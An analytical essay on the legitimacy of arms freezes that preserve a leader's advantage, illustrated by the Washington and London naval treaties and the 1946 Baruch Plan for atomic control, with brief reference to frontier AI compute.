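# Whether a freeze that preserves a technological lead can be legitimate

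## What a freeze does to a lead, and how its legitimacy can be judged

A freeze is an agreement among states to halt or cap the growth of a capability, usually a weapon or technology that all of them consider dangerous. A freeze that the parties intend to lift is a pause. Governments and campaigners have proposed freezes on battleships, nuclear weapons and, most recently, frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. The parties rarely have equal capability when they sign. One state, the leader, has more than the others, and sometimes it is the one proposing the freeze. The trailing states then raise the entrenchment objection, that the freeze would turn a temporary lead into a lasting, legally protected one. The strength of this objection depends first on what the agreement limits.

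### Four kinds of limit

Suppose the leader has 100 units of something and a trailing state has 60. The units could be warships, missile launchers or compute (the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI systems).

A standstill holds each party at its present level, so the two states stay at 100 and 60 while the agreement lasts. A common ceiling sets one limit for everybody. If the ceiling is 100, the leader has to stop at once, while the trailing state may build another 40 units and draw level. A fixed ratio keeps the parties' limits in constant proportion, as the naval powers did in 1922 when they allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five American tons. Because 100 to 60 is already 5 to 3, a 5 to 3 ratio has the same effect as a standstill on the day of signing. The two differ if the parties later raise the limits. If the leader's limit rises to 200, the trailing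 state's rises to 120, and the gap doubles from 40 to 80. An equal growth limit sounds more even-handed but also widens the gap. If both states may grow by 10% a year, they reach about 161 and 97 after five years.

| Limit | Leader | Trailing state | Gap | Trailing state as share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Standstill | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Common ceiling at 100, fully used | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
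| 5 to 3 ratio, limits later raised | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Equal growth of 10% a year, after five years | 161 | 97 | 64 | 60% |

Only the common ceiling changes the proportion between the two. The other limits are forms of grandfathering, which allots future rights in proportion to what each party already has. Under a ratio, the gap widens while the shares stay constant, and which matters more depends on the technology. If the two forces would wear each other down in combat, the share is a reasonable first guide. If some fixed quantity is enough for a decisive result, the absolute numbers matter, because a state that reaches that quantity first gains a great deal.

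A common ceiling also only permits the trailing state to catch up. If that state lacks the money or materials for 40 more units, it stays at 60, and the treaty freezes the gap even though its terms are equal. Negotiators can do more for such a state through differentiated obligations, which set different duties or deadlines for different classes of party. One form is a catch-up allowance, which lets a trailing state keep growing for a set time, or up to a set level, while the leader stays at its current level.

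None of these figures shows who gains from signing, because that depends on the no-agreement baseline, which is what each party could expect without an agreement. If the leader would grow by 10% a year without a treaty and the trailing state by 20%, they would stand at about 161 and 149 after five years, and the trailing state would take the lead during the sixth. A standstill would prevent that. If the growth rates were swapped, the leader would reach 249 and the trailing state 97 after five years, and a standstill would spare the trailing state that gap of 152. The treaty and the starting positions are identical in both cases, so one can't tell from the text alone whether a standstill hurts or helps the trailing state.

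### The entrenchment objection, premise by premise

Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. The lead is contingent. The leader got ahead through timing, resources or luck, and could fall behind again.
2. The freeze makes the lead durable.
3. The lead gives the leader power over the others.
4. The others would not accept the arrangement if they were free to refuse it.
5. So the rule has no authority over them.

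Whether the lead is contingent is a question of fact, but answering it requires forecasting a race that the treaty would stop. Durability is also a factual question. It depends on the kind of limit, how long the limit lasts, and the chance of a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed level. How much power a lead confers is factual too, and varies with the capability. The claim about refusal is partly factual, because it concerns what a government would do under other conditions, but how bad the consequences of refusing can be before a "yes" stops counting as free is a value judgement. The last step rests entirely on values. It needs an unstated premise, that a rule binds only those who would freely accept it, and a defender of the freeze can accept every earlier step and still reject that premise.

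Some evidence suggests that strong states shape arms limits to suit themselves. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* presents a quantitative study by Tobias Risse, which finds that states that are not major powers support arms control less when they have a major power as a rival. Risse argues that major powers steer the negotiations, escape restrictions on their own arms and place heavier ones on their rivals. Between two major powers, rivalry raises both the costs and the benefits of a limit and leaves support about the same. A second-ranked great power may therefore have less reason to fear negotiations than a small state does.

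The inequality can also change its form. Fehl (2013), in *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, traced arms control institutions from 1945 onwards and found no recent trend towards deeper inequality. Instead, she found that new unequal arrangements replace old ones or are added beside them. Her category of hierarchy covers any recognised difference in rights among the members of a group, including standstills and fixed ratios. *Institutionalized Inequality in Global Governance*, a research project at the Frankfurt peace institute HSFK, lists two further forms, exclusive clubs and informal institutions, and notes that both often leave powerful members more room to interpret the rules. A treaty could therefore set the same ceiling for everyone but have an inspectorate that only the leader's friends may join. Removing the unequal numbers from a treaty may not answer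 the entrenchment objection, because the lead could still be protected in other ways.

Some people doubt that the objection deserves an answer. Tannenwald reports in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that conservative critics of arms control think states decide about nuclear weapons on hard security grounds, and that talk of unfairness is a cynical cover for wanting the bomb. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in acquiring nuclear weapons regularly make the same complaint. That seems a good reply, but it shows only that the complaint is not always a cover, and leaves open how often it moves a government that does want the weapon. Albin (1992), in *Fairness Issues in Negotiation*, concedes that parties pick whichever fairness principle suits them, but adds that the tactic would be worthless if nobody really valued fairness. A bad motive does not make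 an argument unsound, though the motive does matter to whether meeting the complaint would change what the state does.

### What it means for a freeze to be legitimate

The objection is missing a premise about legitimacy, the standing of a rule that gives those under it good reason to comply beyond fear of punishment. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, gives a widely used account of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). It separates two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. If it has that right, those who make its rules are morally justified in issuing them and penalizing breaches, and its members have "content-independent"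 reasons to comply, which hold whether or not they like a particular rule. For example, a club member who has promised to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even the silly ones.

Legitimacy in this sense is a lower standard than justice. States disagree about what justice requires, so if they supported only fully just institutions, there would be hardly any they all supported. Progress towards justice also needs working institutions. A freeze can therefore be somewhat unfair to a trailing state and still bind it, so inequality alone does not show that a freeze lacks authority.

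Legitimacy also differs from legality. Buchanan and Keohane reject what they call the Pedigree View, that an institution is legitimate if states created it by consent under the recognised procedures of international law. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and even a weak democracy's signature may mean little if staying out would seriously harm it. So a leader cannot answer the entrenchment objection by pointing to the signatures on the treaty.

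Compliance is also weak evidence that a freeze is legitimate. A state may comply because it benefits or because it fears the consequences of a breach, and in both cases it can stop when circumstances change. Buchanan and Keohane expect support based on moral reasons to be more stable. That stability is a considerable practical advantage for a freeze, since a trailing state that complies only while it is too weak to do otherwise will be tempted to break out of it once it is stronger.

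Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires an institution to have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, chiefly violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and its legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must act with integrity, following its declared procedures and goals. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check that it meets these conditions, and allow its terms to be revised. Buchanan and Keohane recognize that a ban on rights violations alone does not answer the common complaint that rich countries dominate such institutions and take an unjustifiably large share of the gains. They expect disagreement about how much unfairness is too much, so they ask for an institution that outsiders can contest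 and change.

Buchanan and Keohane did not design this standard for a halt in an arms race, but Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and a real democratic public, so there is a precedent for stretching it. It fits a freeze poorly in one respect, because it counts only the consent of democracies, and the trailing state may be a dictatorship, as the Soviet Union was in 1946. Buchanan and Keohane considered requiring every state's consent, to protect the weak, but rejected the idea because it would give tyrannies a veto. That reasoning is persuasive for a trade body. In a freeze, however, the tyranny may be the party that has to stop building, and it then has a veto in practice whether or not the standard grants one. Its agreement matters less as a source of moral authority than because the freeze would not work without it.

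### Five questions for any freeze

We can draw five questions to ask about each historical case and proposal from this standard and Cecilia Albin's studies of fairness in international negotiation.

The first is whether consent was free. Buchanan and Keohane note the common view that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and doubt that a weak state's WTO membership meets that standard. Albin (2002), in *Getting to Fairness*, describes a stricter test from the philosopher Brian Barry, under which terms are just if the parties could freely agree on them when all were equally well placed to reject them. Hardly any arms treaty would pass that test. A workable version is whether the trailing state could have refused without the leader punishing it, and whether it had a real part in drafting the terms. There is modest evidence that the drafting affects results. *Bargaining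 over Weapons*, a statistical study of twenty arms control negotiations, found that procedural justice had strong effects on the effectiveness of the ten bilateral talks and none on that of the ten multilateral ones. About five of the bilateral talks accounted for most of the effect.

The next test is whether each party is better off than it would have been without the freeze. Albin, in *Justice, Fairness and Negotiation*, describes negotiation as a procedure that parties accept only while it promises them at least as much as their alternatives. But a leader can worsen the trailing state's alternatives. If it threatens an all-out race or an attack, the trailing state's no-agreement baseline drops and almost any treaty looks like a gain. The baseline should therefore exclude harms that the leader threatens only to get a signature. The danger that the freeze is meant to avert still belongs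 in the baseline, since both sides would face it without an agreement.

A freeze should also require a concession from the leader. The negotiators whom Albin interviewed thought reciprocity essential to fairness, but they expected each party to concede as much as it could, not an equal amount. In a standstill the leader gives up future growth, which is a large concession if it was about to extend its lead but a trivial one if it had run out of money or ideas. Principles alone do not settle how much the leader owes. The trailing state can appeal to equality and ask for a common ceiling, while the leader can appeal to proportionality and ask for a ratio based on present holdings. But proportionality can just as reasonably mean matching burdens to each party's ability to bear them, which would put the heavier duty on the leader. Albin concludes that fairness in practice means a balanced settlement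 of conflicting claims, one that tolerates some inequality of power without simply mirroring it. Because a bare standstill reproduces the existing inequality exactly, on this view it needs some addition, such as compensating the trailing state for accepting the limit with money, technology, access, security guarantees or restraint by the leader.

One test of a freeze's legitimacy is whether the inequality it preserves ends, or at least comes up for review. The simplest way to ensure this is a sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a set date unless the parties renew it. Albin counts built-in ways to revise an agreement when circumstances change among the things that make it acceptable, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty. Tannenwald thinks unequal rules can win wide support as long as the inequality has a principled basis. In the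 Non-Proliferation Treaty, that basis was a promise of eventual nuclear disarmament, and she attributes the treaty's trouble to the growing belief that what was meant to be a transition had become permanent. A review that only let states record their dissatisfaction would not have cured this, so the trailing states need some power to change the terms or to leave.

The last question is whether promises to the trailing side are enforceable. The trailing state typically gives something up on the first day and is compensated over years, during which it may lose the means to insist on what it was promised. Albin's list also includes monitoring and guarantees, and an institution that professes one goal and pursues another fails Buchanan and Keohane's integrity test. Signs of enforceability would be a specific duty with a date, someone who can establish that the leader has missed it, and a consequence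 that the leader cannot block.

A freeze need not do well on all five. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of their substantive criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them. They also allow that an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, if having no institution would be grim enough, and if it has the resources and political will to correct the fault. Defenders of a freeze that preserves a lead will rely on the grimness of the alternative, and how grim it must be is partly a quantitative question. But a leader that intends to keep its advantage permanently cannot meet the condition about correcting the fault.

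## The naval ratios of 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Japan and Britain were in a naval arms race. Congress had authorised a programme in 1916 to give the United States a fleet equal to any in the world. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain, which had long had the largest navy, was reluctantly preparing to compete. In November 1921 President Warren Harding brought the naval powers together in Washington. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing that they stop building at once and scrap much of what they had. Five powers signed the resulting treaty on 6 February 1922, and the ratio it fixed lasted until the end of 1936.

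### What the treaty limited

The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) deals mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that then decided naval wars. The powers could keep the existing ships it named and had to scrap the rest, including those under construction. They had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for war and eighteen to finish destroying it. With a few exceptions, no power could lay down a new capital ship until November 1931. After that, new ships could replace old ones up to a permanent limit for each navy.

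| Power | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Share of US limit | Carrier limit (tons) | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 525,850 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 558,950 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 221,170 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 182,800 |

The last column mixes long and metric tons, which differ by less than 2%, and the American and British figures include unfinished ships. A power could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches.

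The treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936, and would end for all five powers two years after any one of them gave notice. This was weaker than a sunset clause, because the limits would stay in force if nobody acted. A power that thought its security had changed could also call a conference, but any amendment needed the others' agreement, so Japan's real leverage was its right to leave.

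### Why Japan asked for 70% and signed for 60%

The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of American strength since 1907, based on a calculation about war that the historian Sadao Asada reconstructs in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. Japanese intelligence had learned that American planners thought they needed at least a three-to-two superiority to cross the Pacific and blockade Japan, which would mean a Japanese fleet no larger than 67% of the American one. A ratio of 70% would leave the Americans just short of that superiority, and 60% would put them just over it, so both navies saw the dispute over the ratio as a dispute about whether the United States could win.

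Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, gave up the demand for a 70% ratio. He had designed the eight-eight plan, but in 1919, with Japan in a post-war recession, he told a parliamentary budget committee that the country was "simply not up to" a race with the United States. He believed that a fleet was worth only as much as the industry and commerce behind it, and that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence.

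Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact about American industry. Because the United States could build warships quickly once a war began, it could manage with a modest peacetime fleet, whereas Japan had to have its ships ready and win early. He also argued that a sovereign state had a right to parity, ten to ten, and that 70% was therefore already a concession. His entrenchment objection, which he never dropped, was that Hughes was demanding that Japan freeze the status quo and accept an "unequal treaty".

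Tomosaburō overruled Kanji. He had already ignored a navy committee that called 70% an absolute requirement, and he got Tokyo's approval through a private channel while Kanji cabled his dissent without telling him. On the day Japan accepted, witnesses saw Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

The American negotiators knew more about Japan's position than the Japanese realised. Herbert Yardley's code-breaking office, which the State Department and the army jointly funded, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. A U.S. Army history reports that his staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the various delegations. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the messages showed that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were seeking.

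It is hard to say how much the decrypts changed the outcome. By Asada's account, Tomosaburō decided to accept as soon as he heard Hughes's speech. Later that month the press quoted him asking for only "slightly greater than 60 percent", and in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes told the ambassador to press the Japanese government to drop even that. Hughes probably knew from the decrypts that he could safely refuse the last few percentage points. Japan's consent was free in the sense that it could still have said no, but only the United States knew how far the other side would go.

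### Bases in exchange for ships

Japan won changes to Hughes's plan. It kept the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that it had rushed to complete, and in return the United States finished two extra battleships and Britain built two. Japan's larger gain was Article XIX, on bases. According to State Department minutes from 1936, this article originated in a private conversation on 1 December 1921 between Tomosaburō and the British delegate Arthur Balfour.

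Article XIX barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications or naval bases on specified Pacific islands, and from strengthening coastal defences or enlarging repair facilities there. For the United States, the ban covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the British islands east of 110° longitude, but not Singapore, which lies west of that line. For Japan, it covered Formosa, the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other island groups.

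Tomosaburō thought, with good reason, that the American bases mattered more than what Asada calls hairsplitting over ratios. An American fleet fighting near Japan would be thousands of miles from Hawaii, the nearest place where the United States could still develop a major base. This distance made up for much of the tonnage Japan had conceded. John Maurer, co-editor of the volume in which Asada writes, judges that the trade left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Some Americans said so at the time. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reproduces a critique that dismisses the argument over 60 or 70% as "a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective.

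The restraint on bases was well designed as compensation for Japan. It began with the limits on ships and lasted exactly as long, so Japan never had to wait for the leading powers to deliver anything. Those powers also gave up little by agreeing to it. Maurer notes that neither Washington nor London wanted to pay for big forward bases anyway.

### Whether Japan could have built more without a treaty

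Defenders of the ratio say it gave Japan a larger relative fleet than its industry could have achieved. An encyclopedia entry, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan at 55% of American capital-ship strength when the talks opened, with an economy 18% the size of America's. If these rough figures are about right, Japan secured 60% of the capital-ship strength of a country with more than five times its output.

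If Japan had built everything it planned, however, it would have done better without the treaty. Maurer cites an Admiralty projection in which the United States would have had 24 modern capital ships by 1928 and Japan would have completed its eight-eight programme, giving it 16 ships, or 67% of the American total. But Japan almost certainly could not have completed the programme. Tomosaburō had concluded that his own programme would never be carried out, and that racing the United States would mean financial ruin.

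It is less certain that the Americans would have finished their ships. The arms control analyst Bruce Berkowitz argues that domestic opposition to military spending would have stopped the battleships anyway, which would mean that the treaty was almost irrelevant and the Americans conceded little. Maurer disagrees. Harding expected Congress to rally behind the building programme if other powers rejected a generous offer, and he said privately that the United States would then enter a naval race. Harding's threat does not count towards Japan's no-agreement baseline, but most of the programme does, because Congress had authorised these ships five years earlier and several were well advanced. On that basis the Americans gave up a great deal, because the finished ships would have given them the world's strongest battle fleet by the mid-1920s.

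The best evidence that Japan gained comes from its own navy. In 1928 a confidential committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō reported that the treaty was "on the whole advantageous". The committee reasoned that Japan, being much weaker industrially, did better to keep the two larger powers tied to the 10:10:6 ratio. Supporters of naval limitation dominated the committee, so its view was not that of the whole navy. Still, its members were professionals who had no need to flatter the Americans, and their judgement seems right.

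### The question of status

None of this answered Kanji, who compared Japan with the United States, while Tomosaburō compared the fleet Japan had under the treaty with the fleet it would have had without one. A country can gain from an agreement and still resent the rank it is given, and a better estimate of shipyard output will not remove that resentment.

Tomosaburō had also silenced the opposition without persuading it, so Japan's government had consented to a ratio that much of its navy did not accept. Cuts in personnel followed the cuts in ships, and the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. He became prime minister that June, already ill, and died in August 1923. Earlier that year he had reluctantly approved a revised defence policy that treated the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both army and navy and a clash with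 it as inevitable. Only a year after the signing, Japan's official planning contradicted its reasons for signing.

France had a similar grievance, with far less material cause. Its naval planners worried mostly about Italy, which lay beside the sea lanes that French colonial troops would use to reach Europe in a war. Hughes left both countries out of the first round of bargaining and then, on 15 December 1921, offered them 175,000 tons each. France had claimed 350,000 and equality with Japan. The next day Hughes warned Premier Aristide Briand in a letter that the conference's success depended on France, and that France should be rebuilding, not buying battleships. Joel Blatt, who wrote the chapter on France, reads the letter as a barely veiled financial threat from France's largest creditor. Briand gave way on 18 December, on condition that no ratio applied to lighter ships. France's consent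 was therefore less free than Japan's, although what it gave up mattered less.

France lost almost nothing it wanted. Its navy had put aside building capital ships in 1920, and its minister said he would not "spend one centime" on the permitted 175,000 tons. The ships France kept in 1922 outweighed Italy's by about a fifth, and with no limit on cruisers or submarines it could build the Mediterranean fleet it had planned. Yet French nationalists called the conference a second Trafalgar, and anger about it helped bring down Briand's government. Parliament approved the treaty in 1923 only with a reservation that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests.

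### The London compromise of 1930

The treaty did not cap smaller warships, so the competition shifted to them. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to set limits, mostly because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. The Japanese delegates there had been ready to accept 65% in cruisers and destroyers, but the navy ministry in Tokyo ordered them to withdraw the offer. Even the Nomura committee, which defended the 60% for battleships, called 70% in smaller ships essential to Japan's existence. Its members saw no contradiction, because Japan had received Article XIX in return for accepting the lower ratio in battleships, and nobody was offering a similar concession for cruisers.

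The powers met again in London in 1930 and signed a treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, that extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. On smaller ships, the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo had worked out a compromise that, on paper, came close to meeting Japan's demands.

| Class of ship | What the Japanese navy wanted | What the compromise gave |
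|---|---|---|
| All smaller warships together | 70% of American tonnage | 69.75% |
| Heavy cruisers | 70% | 60%, but slightly over 70% in practice until 1936 |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

Japan's heavy-cruiser ratio depended on an American promise not to complete three ships while the treaty lasted. After that, the ratio would drop towards 60% unless Japan negotiated something better. Japan obtained full equality in submarines, but its navy was furious. The navy planned to use submarines to wear down the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific, rather than to fight American submarines, so the size of its own force mattered more than the ratio. Parity at 52,700 tons was therefore worse than inferiority at 78,000.

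Kanji, by now chief of the Naval General Staff, told Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that he was absolutely opposed to the compromise, but Hamaguchi accepted it. Critics then accused Hamaguchi of violating the "right of supreme command". Japan's constitution gave command of the army and navy to the emperor, and the general staffs maintained that they, not the cabinet, advised him on it. If the size of the fleet was a matter of command, a prime minister could not settle it over the naval staff's objections. Officials in the navy ministry replied that armaments were a budget question and so belonged to the government. Opponents invoked the emperor's authority against the treaty even though he had urged Hamaguchi to conclude it quickly. In November 1930 an assassin shot Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound.

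In July 1930 Japan's Supreme Military Council formally told the emperor that the navy opposed any continuation of the London treaty beyond 1936. The expiry date had helped the government get the treaty through, but it now gave the treaty's opponents a deadline to work towards.

### Parity or nothing

When preparatory talks for the next conference opened in London in 1934, Japan asked for a common ceiling instead of the 70% it had sought before. Ambassador Saito Hirosi said Japan would discard half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted the same maximum, according to *Japan to Act*, a press report in Papers Past. His note ending the Washington treaty, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for abolishing the ratio system and making deep cuts in offensive warships. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which would have spared it the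 blame, but none agreed.

Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied on 29 December. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) granted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty, but argued that states were entitled to equal security, which did not require equal armaments. The military argument for this was serious, because the United States had two oceans to guard and only part of its fleet would ever reach Japan. An American admiral had told the Japanese in 1927 that even a 50% fleet would practically assure them of parity in their own waters. Equal fleets would have made Japan safe from the United States and left American possessions in the western Pacific exposed to Japanese attack. But "equality of security" also appealed to the states with larger fleets, because it let them decide how much security a smaller fleet provided.

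Japan's notice of withdrawal took effect on the last day of 1936, under the procedure that the treaty provided. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) describes "great rejoicings" in the Japanese navy, where senior officers sent the news by wireless to squadron commanders.

### Why the ratio ended

Japan's stated reason for giving notice was the inequality itself, and the resentment was real. But resentment does not fully explain the timing, because Japan had lived with the same ratio for twelve years. A slightly higher ratio would not have ended the resentment, since by the late 1920s Kanji thought even 70% too low. France also felt humiliated by the treaty, but it had no plans that the battleship limits obstructed, and it did not give notice.

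Domestic politics explains more of how the change happened. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, locates the opposition mainly in the Naval General Staff, whose officers fought the navy ministry throughout the 1920s and won in the next decade. Osumi Mineo, an ally of Kanji's who became navy minister in 1933, forced out or retired the senior officers who had supported limitation. Public opinion had also moved. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaigns, finds that the navy lost control of the debate after the London conference and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and began trying to regain it in mid-1933. Still, the faction had existed since 1922 and needed something to help it persuade people outside the navy.

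The naval treaty was part of a larger settlement in which Japan also gave up its alliance with Britain and signed a Nine-Power Treaty on China. With the ratio and Article XIX in force, neither Japan nor the United States could easily attack across the Pacific, which suited Japan while it mainly wanted to be safe at home. The arrangement suited Japan much less once it was conquering Manchuria, because it then also wanted a fleet strong enough to keep the Americans from interfering. Maurer concludes that the system could not accommodate Japan's territorial ambitions, and adds that the Depression and the fighting in China had radicalised its politics. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that goes together with settling political conflicts from arms control that is confined to technical limits. That distinction fits this history, since the limits on ships remained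 after 1931 even though the understanding about China no longer held.

That account seems the strongest, though it still gives the inequality a role. Tomosaburō's successors could defend the ratio only by telling the public that Japan was too weak to do better, while their opponents could call it an insult. An equal limit would have deprived the opponents of that argument. By 1934, however, it would also have helped Japan dominate the western Pacific while Japan was expanding in China, and the Americans had less reason to agree to that than they would have had in 1922.

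## The Baruch Plan of 1946

Japan had a large fleet to bargain with in 1921, but in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. It asked every other country not to build any, and offered to give up its own once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The plan would have ended with the same limit for every country, zero atomic weapons. The dispute was over the transition to that limit.

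The negotiations took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states that the General Assembly created in January 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union agreed to the commission only if it answered on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

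A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded that inspection alone could not work. Producing atomic energy involves much the same steps for peaceful uses as for bombs, so a country could keep its promise for years and then convert its plants. One uranium-separation plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Governments that suspected their rivals of cheating would also have a strong motive to cheat.

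The consultants therefore proposed giving the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority instead of leaving it to individual nations. The Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and would eventually do all the research on explosives. Countries could still run power stations and laboratories under its licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any nation running a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

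This was substantial compensation for the trailing states, which would gain plants on their own soil and a share in the knowledge. It also created a risk for the leader. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months, or perhaps less, if it seized one of the Authority's plants.

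### What Baruch changed

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech to the commission on 14 June, kept most of the consultants' scheme but left more of the industry in private hands. Its main addition was punishment for violations, a subject the consultants had deliberately avoided to keep from suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted the treaty to define violations as international crimes, with penalties that were as immediate and certain as possible and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that a country could finish a bomb perhaps a year after seizing a plant, which would leave no time for long debate.

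The worry behind this was reasonable. Oppenheimer, the consultants' physicist, expected the American people to act quickly against a violator. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, doubted they would in his *Memorandum of Conversation*, because everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the war and done nothing to prepare.

Acheson thought that no treaty clause could solve the problem of enforcement. In November 1946 he explained why to an adviser at the United Nations, who recorded the discussion in a *Memorandum of Conversation* (Ross). If the Soviet Union, the violator everyone had in mind, broke the treaty, Acheson expected the members to divide into two blocs and go to war, whatever the voting rules were. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk" and complained that Baruch had led the United States into an insoluble problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International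 Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI and similar technologies, also judge that the veto was probably worthless strategically. If so, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union for a concession that it was bound to resent and that would have gained the United States little.

### Who would give up what first

Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over full information about production only after "an adequate system for control" was working and the punishments were in place. The consultants had set no date for these steps either. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that their plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority started work.

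The Authority's first task would be to survey the world's uranium and bring it under its control. Without uranium, a country that had no bombs could not make any. Meanwhile, the United States would still have its stockpile and could add to it. During the transition, the plan was therefore harsher on the trailing states than a standstill, which would also have stopped the United States from building more bombs.

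Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would have to disclose its resources at the start, while the United States could abandon the process partway through and lose little. They attribute this feature to Baruch, but much of it was already in the consultants' report, which also put raw materials first. Barnard and colleagues even presented it as an advantage, assuring American readers that the country would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down during the transition.

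It was also unclear what would count as adequate control. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, advised Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on bomb production until inspection had been tested and found effective, and until the peace treaties with the wartime enemies had been ratified. Baruch told the commission that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed a guarantee of safety against germ weapons, gas and perhaps war itself, though no inspector could have certified safety from war.

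Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the plan's order. The *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have required all parties to renounce atomic weapons and to destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), he also proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to consider policing and sanctions. The ban would not wait for the committees' results.

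| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium everywhere | The United States destroys its bombs, and all parties promise not to make any |
| Later | The Authority takes over production plants, and the United States releases more knowledge | The parties work out controls |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and gives up its stock | Controls take effect |
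| Veto over penalties | None | Each permanent member keeps it |
| Exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Under the sequence the Soviet Union proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no means of checking whether the Soviets were secretly building their own. The United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw the bomb as its protection against the Soviet army in Europe. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report from July, describes the Dutch delegate listing earlier weapons bans that had failed. Gromyko answered some of the criticism that month. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but he also argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

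Under the sequence the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb programme while its main rival stayed armed. If the agreement had then failed, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known much more about where the Soviet mines and plants were. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, openly made the entrenchment objection in October, condemning the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Gromyko had already asked why anyone should go on stockpiling atomic weapons if all countries agreed to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The question was fair, and the Americans had no good answer beyond their distrust of the Soviet Union.

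### Knowledge could not be handed back

If the United States had scrapped its atomic bombs, it would still have had the people who knew how to make more. Even if it had disarmed first, as Gromyko wanted, it could have rebuilt its arsenal sooner than most countries could have built a first bomb, especially if it had kept its plants. Disarmament would therefore have left it with part of its lead, whereas scrapping a battleship in 1922 removed most of the advantage the ship gave its owner.

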